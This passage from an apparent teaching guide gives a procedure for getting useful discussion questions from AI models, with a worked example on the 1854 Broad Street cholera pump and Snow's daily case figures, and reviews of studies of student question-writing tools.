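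2. Supply the text and the class's level. (Partly tested, with mixed results.) In the study by Holub and colleagues, stating the level improved overall quality in four of six matched comparisons. Supplying lesson materials improved it in none, despite the paper's conclusion that materials help. The judge may have preferred questions about the topic in general to ones tied to a particular lesson. It still seems wise to supply the text, because models may invent whatever is missing. One speech in the 2025 contest mentioned an agreement without naming it, and many systems made up the missing information.

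3. Ask for several candidates. (Tested on debate texts.) Eight is a sensible number, and the teacher should do the choosing.

4. List what each question presupposes and check it in the text. The model can draft the list, but the teacher has to do the checking. (Reasoned advice.)

5. Delete any suggested answers, including lists of factors to consider. A class that needs a hint can have one later. (Reasoned advice.)

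6. Write down two replies that a well-prepared student could defend. If the second is hard to think of, the question probably has only one good answer. This also gives the teacher a head start on follow-up questions. (Reasoned advice, though it rests on the classroom research on authentic questions.)

7. Keep one task per question. MAIKE's designers limited each of its messages to one question, and Uçar and colleagues recorded whether questions called for one answer or several, but neither group tested whether single questions work better. (Reasoned advice.)

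A teacher can also use the coaching method by replying to a promising but flawed draft with a question such as "What does this take for granted?" Two or three rounds are probably enough.

### The procedure applied to the Broad Street pump

Suppose a teacher wants 14-year-olds to practice judging evidence, using a short passage about the 1854 cholera outbreak in Soho. The request might be:

> My students are 14. Using the attached passage, write eight discussion questions that would get them arguing about what counts as proof. Give each question one task and don't suggest answers. Under each question, list everything it takes for granted and quote the sentence in the passage that supports it.

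Models don't always follow such instructions, so one of the eight might still read: "Why did removing the pump handle end the epidemic? Consider the contaminated water, Snow's map and the officials' quick action, and explain what this teaches us today."

The first part assumes that the officials removed the handle, that the epidemic ended, and that removing the handle ended it. The first two are true. To support the third, the model might quote a sentence from the passage such as "The officials removed the handle, and the outbreak soon ended," but that sentence gives only the order of events. Other passages state the causal claim outright, so a second source is worth checking.

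In this case the second source can be the daily figures John Snow published in 1855, which count people who died of cholera by the day they fell ill.

| Date in 1854 | Fatal cases that began that day |
|---|---|
| August 31 | 56 |
| September 1 | 143 |
| September 3 | 54 |
| September 5 | 36 |
| September 7 | 28 |
| September 8 (handle removed) | 12 |
| September 10 | 5 |

New fatal cases had already fallen by 80% from their peak by the day before officials removed the pump handle. Snow thought that people fleeing the area had greatly reduced the number of deaths. The draft question therefore asks students to explain something that the evidence doesn't establish.

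The teacher can now delete the list of things to consider and the second task, about lessons for today. That leaves a question about cause, which the teacher could revise to: "New cases had fallen sharply before the officials removed the handle. What can we learn about the pump from the removal, and what can't we?"

Students could defend at least two replies. One student could say that we learn almost nothing from what happened after the pump handle was removed, because cases were already falling and kept falling afterwards, as they might have done if the pump had been harmless. On this view, the case against the pump rests on Snow's map and the brewery workers. Another could say that the removal provides weak evidence for Snow's theory, because there was no new wave of cases among people who lived near the disabled pump, which his theory would have struggled to explain.

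A well-prepared teacher could then add that a man in the house beside the pump fell ill on the day officials removed the handle. His baby daughter had died of cholera there a few days earlier, and a later inspection found that waste from the house could leak into the well. So the removal may have prevented a second outbreak even though it didn't end the first. Students who said we can learn almost nothing about the pump from the removal could still argue that it was the right decision.

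The first sentence of the revised question gives away that cases were already falling. A more advanced class could get the table and the question without that sentence, and might enjoy finding the problem themselves. For a discussion of how officials should act when they are uncertain, the earlier question about whether they had enough evidence to remove the handle would work better.

### Students as critics and authors

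A teacher can have the class improve a model's weak questions. *Does AI Ask Good Questions?* (Tilghman, 2024) describes an activity from Washington University in St. Louis in which students ask ChatGPT for discussion questions about a text or an artistic work. They discuss what makes a question good, judge ChatGPT's attempts and rewrite them to be more thought-provoking. The activity is promising, but Tilghman hadn't used it in a course when she published it. Poor questions suit it well because they give students more to fix.

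Students can also write the questions themselves. Nystrand found that students' questions were the most likely to start a discussion, which gives this approach some support. *AI and critical thinking* (Phan, Yukhymenko-Lescroart and Bonk, 2026) reports how 178 trainee teachers at a California university described their experience with Ask.SMILE, a tool that ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Each had to write at least 50 questions. The tool rated every question from level 1 (recall) to level 5 (evaluate or create) and suggested improvements instead of answering it.

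Most participants liked the tool, and 75% reported becoming competitive about reaching higher levels. But 66% chose the survey option "ask more hypothetical questions to get level 5", 71% had asked the same question repeatedly in different words, and only 30% reported that they truly wanted to know the answer and didn't much care about the level. Rewording can improve a question, but it can also be a way to find out what the software rewards. "What if Snow had never made his map?" might earn a high rating, but a class could quickly run out of things to say about it.

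Phan and colleagues conclude that Ask.SMILE helped participants write higher-level questions and think more critically. But they analyzed only survey answers, not the questions participants wrote or any test of critical thinking. The survey was also part of a graded course, which may have encouraged favorable answers. More than a quarter of the participants had trouble thinking of questions, so a class asked to write 50 questions each may need help getting started.

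Asking each student for one question and letting the class choose which to discuss would probably work better than asking a model for 50. Students would be writing for classmates who have to answer, and a question that only sounds impressive would soon fail in discussion. A class that isn't ready for this could start by repairing the draft about the pump handle, using Snow's daily figures. Some students will probably still explain how removing the handle ended the epidemic, and the teacher can then ask them what happened between September 1 and September 7.
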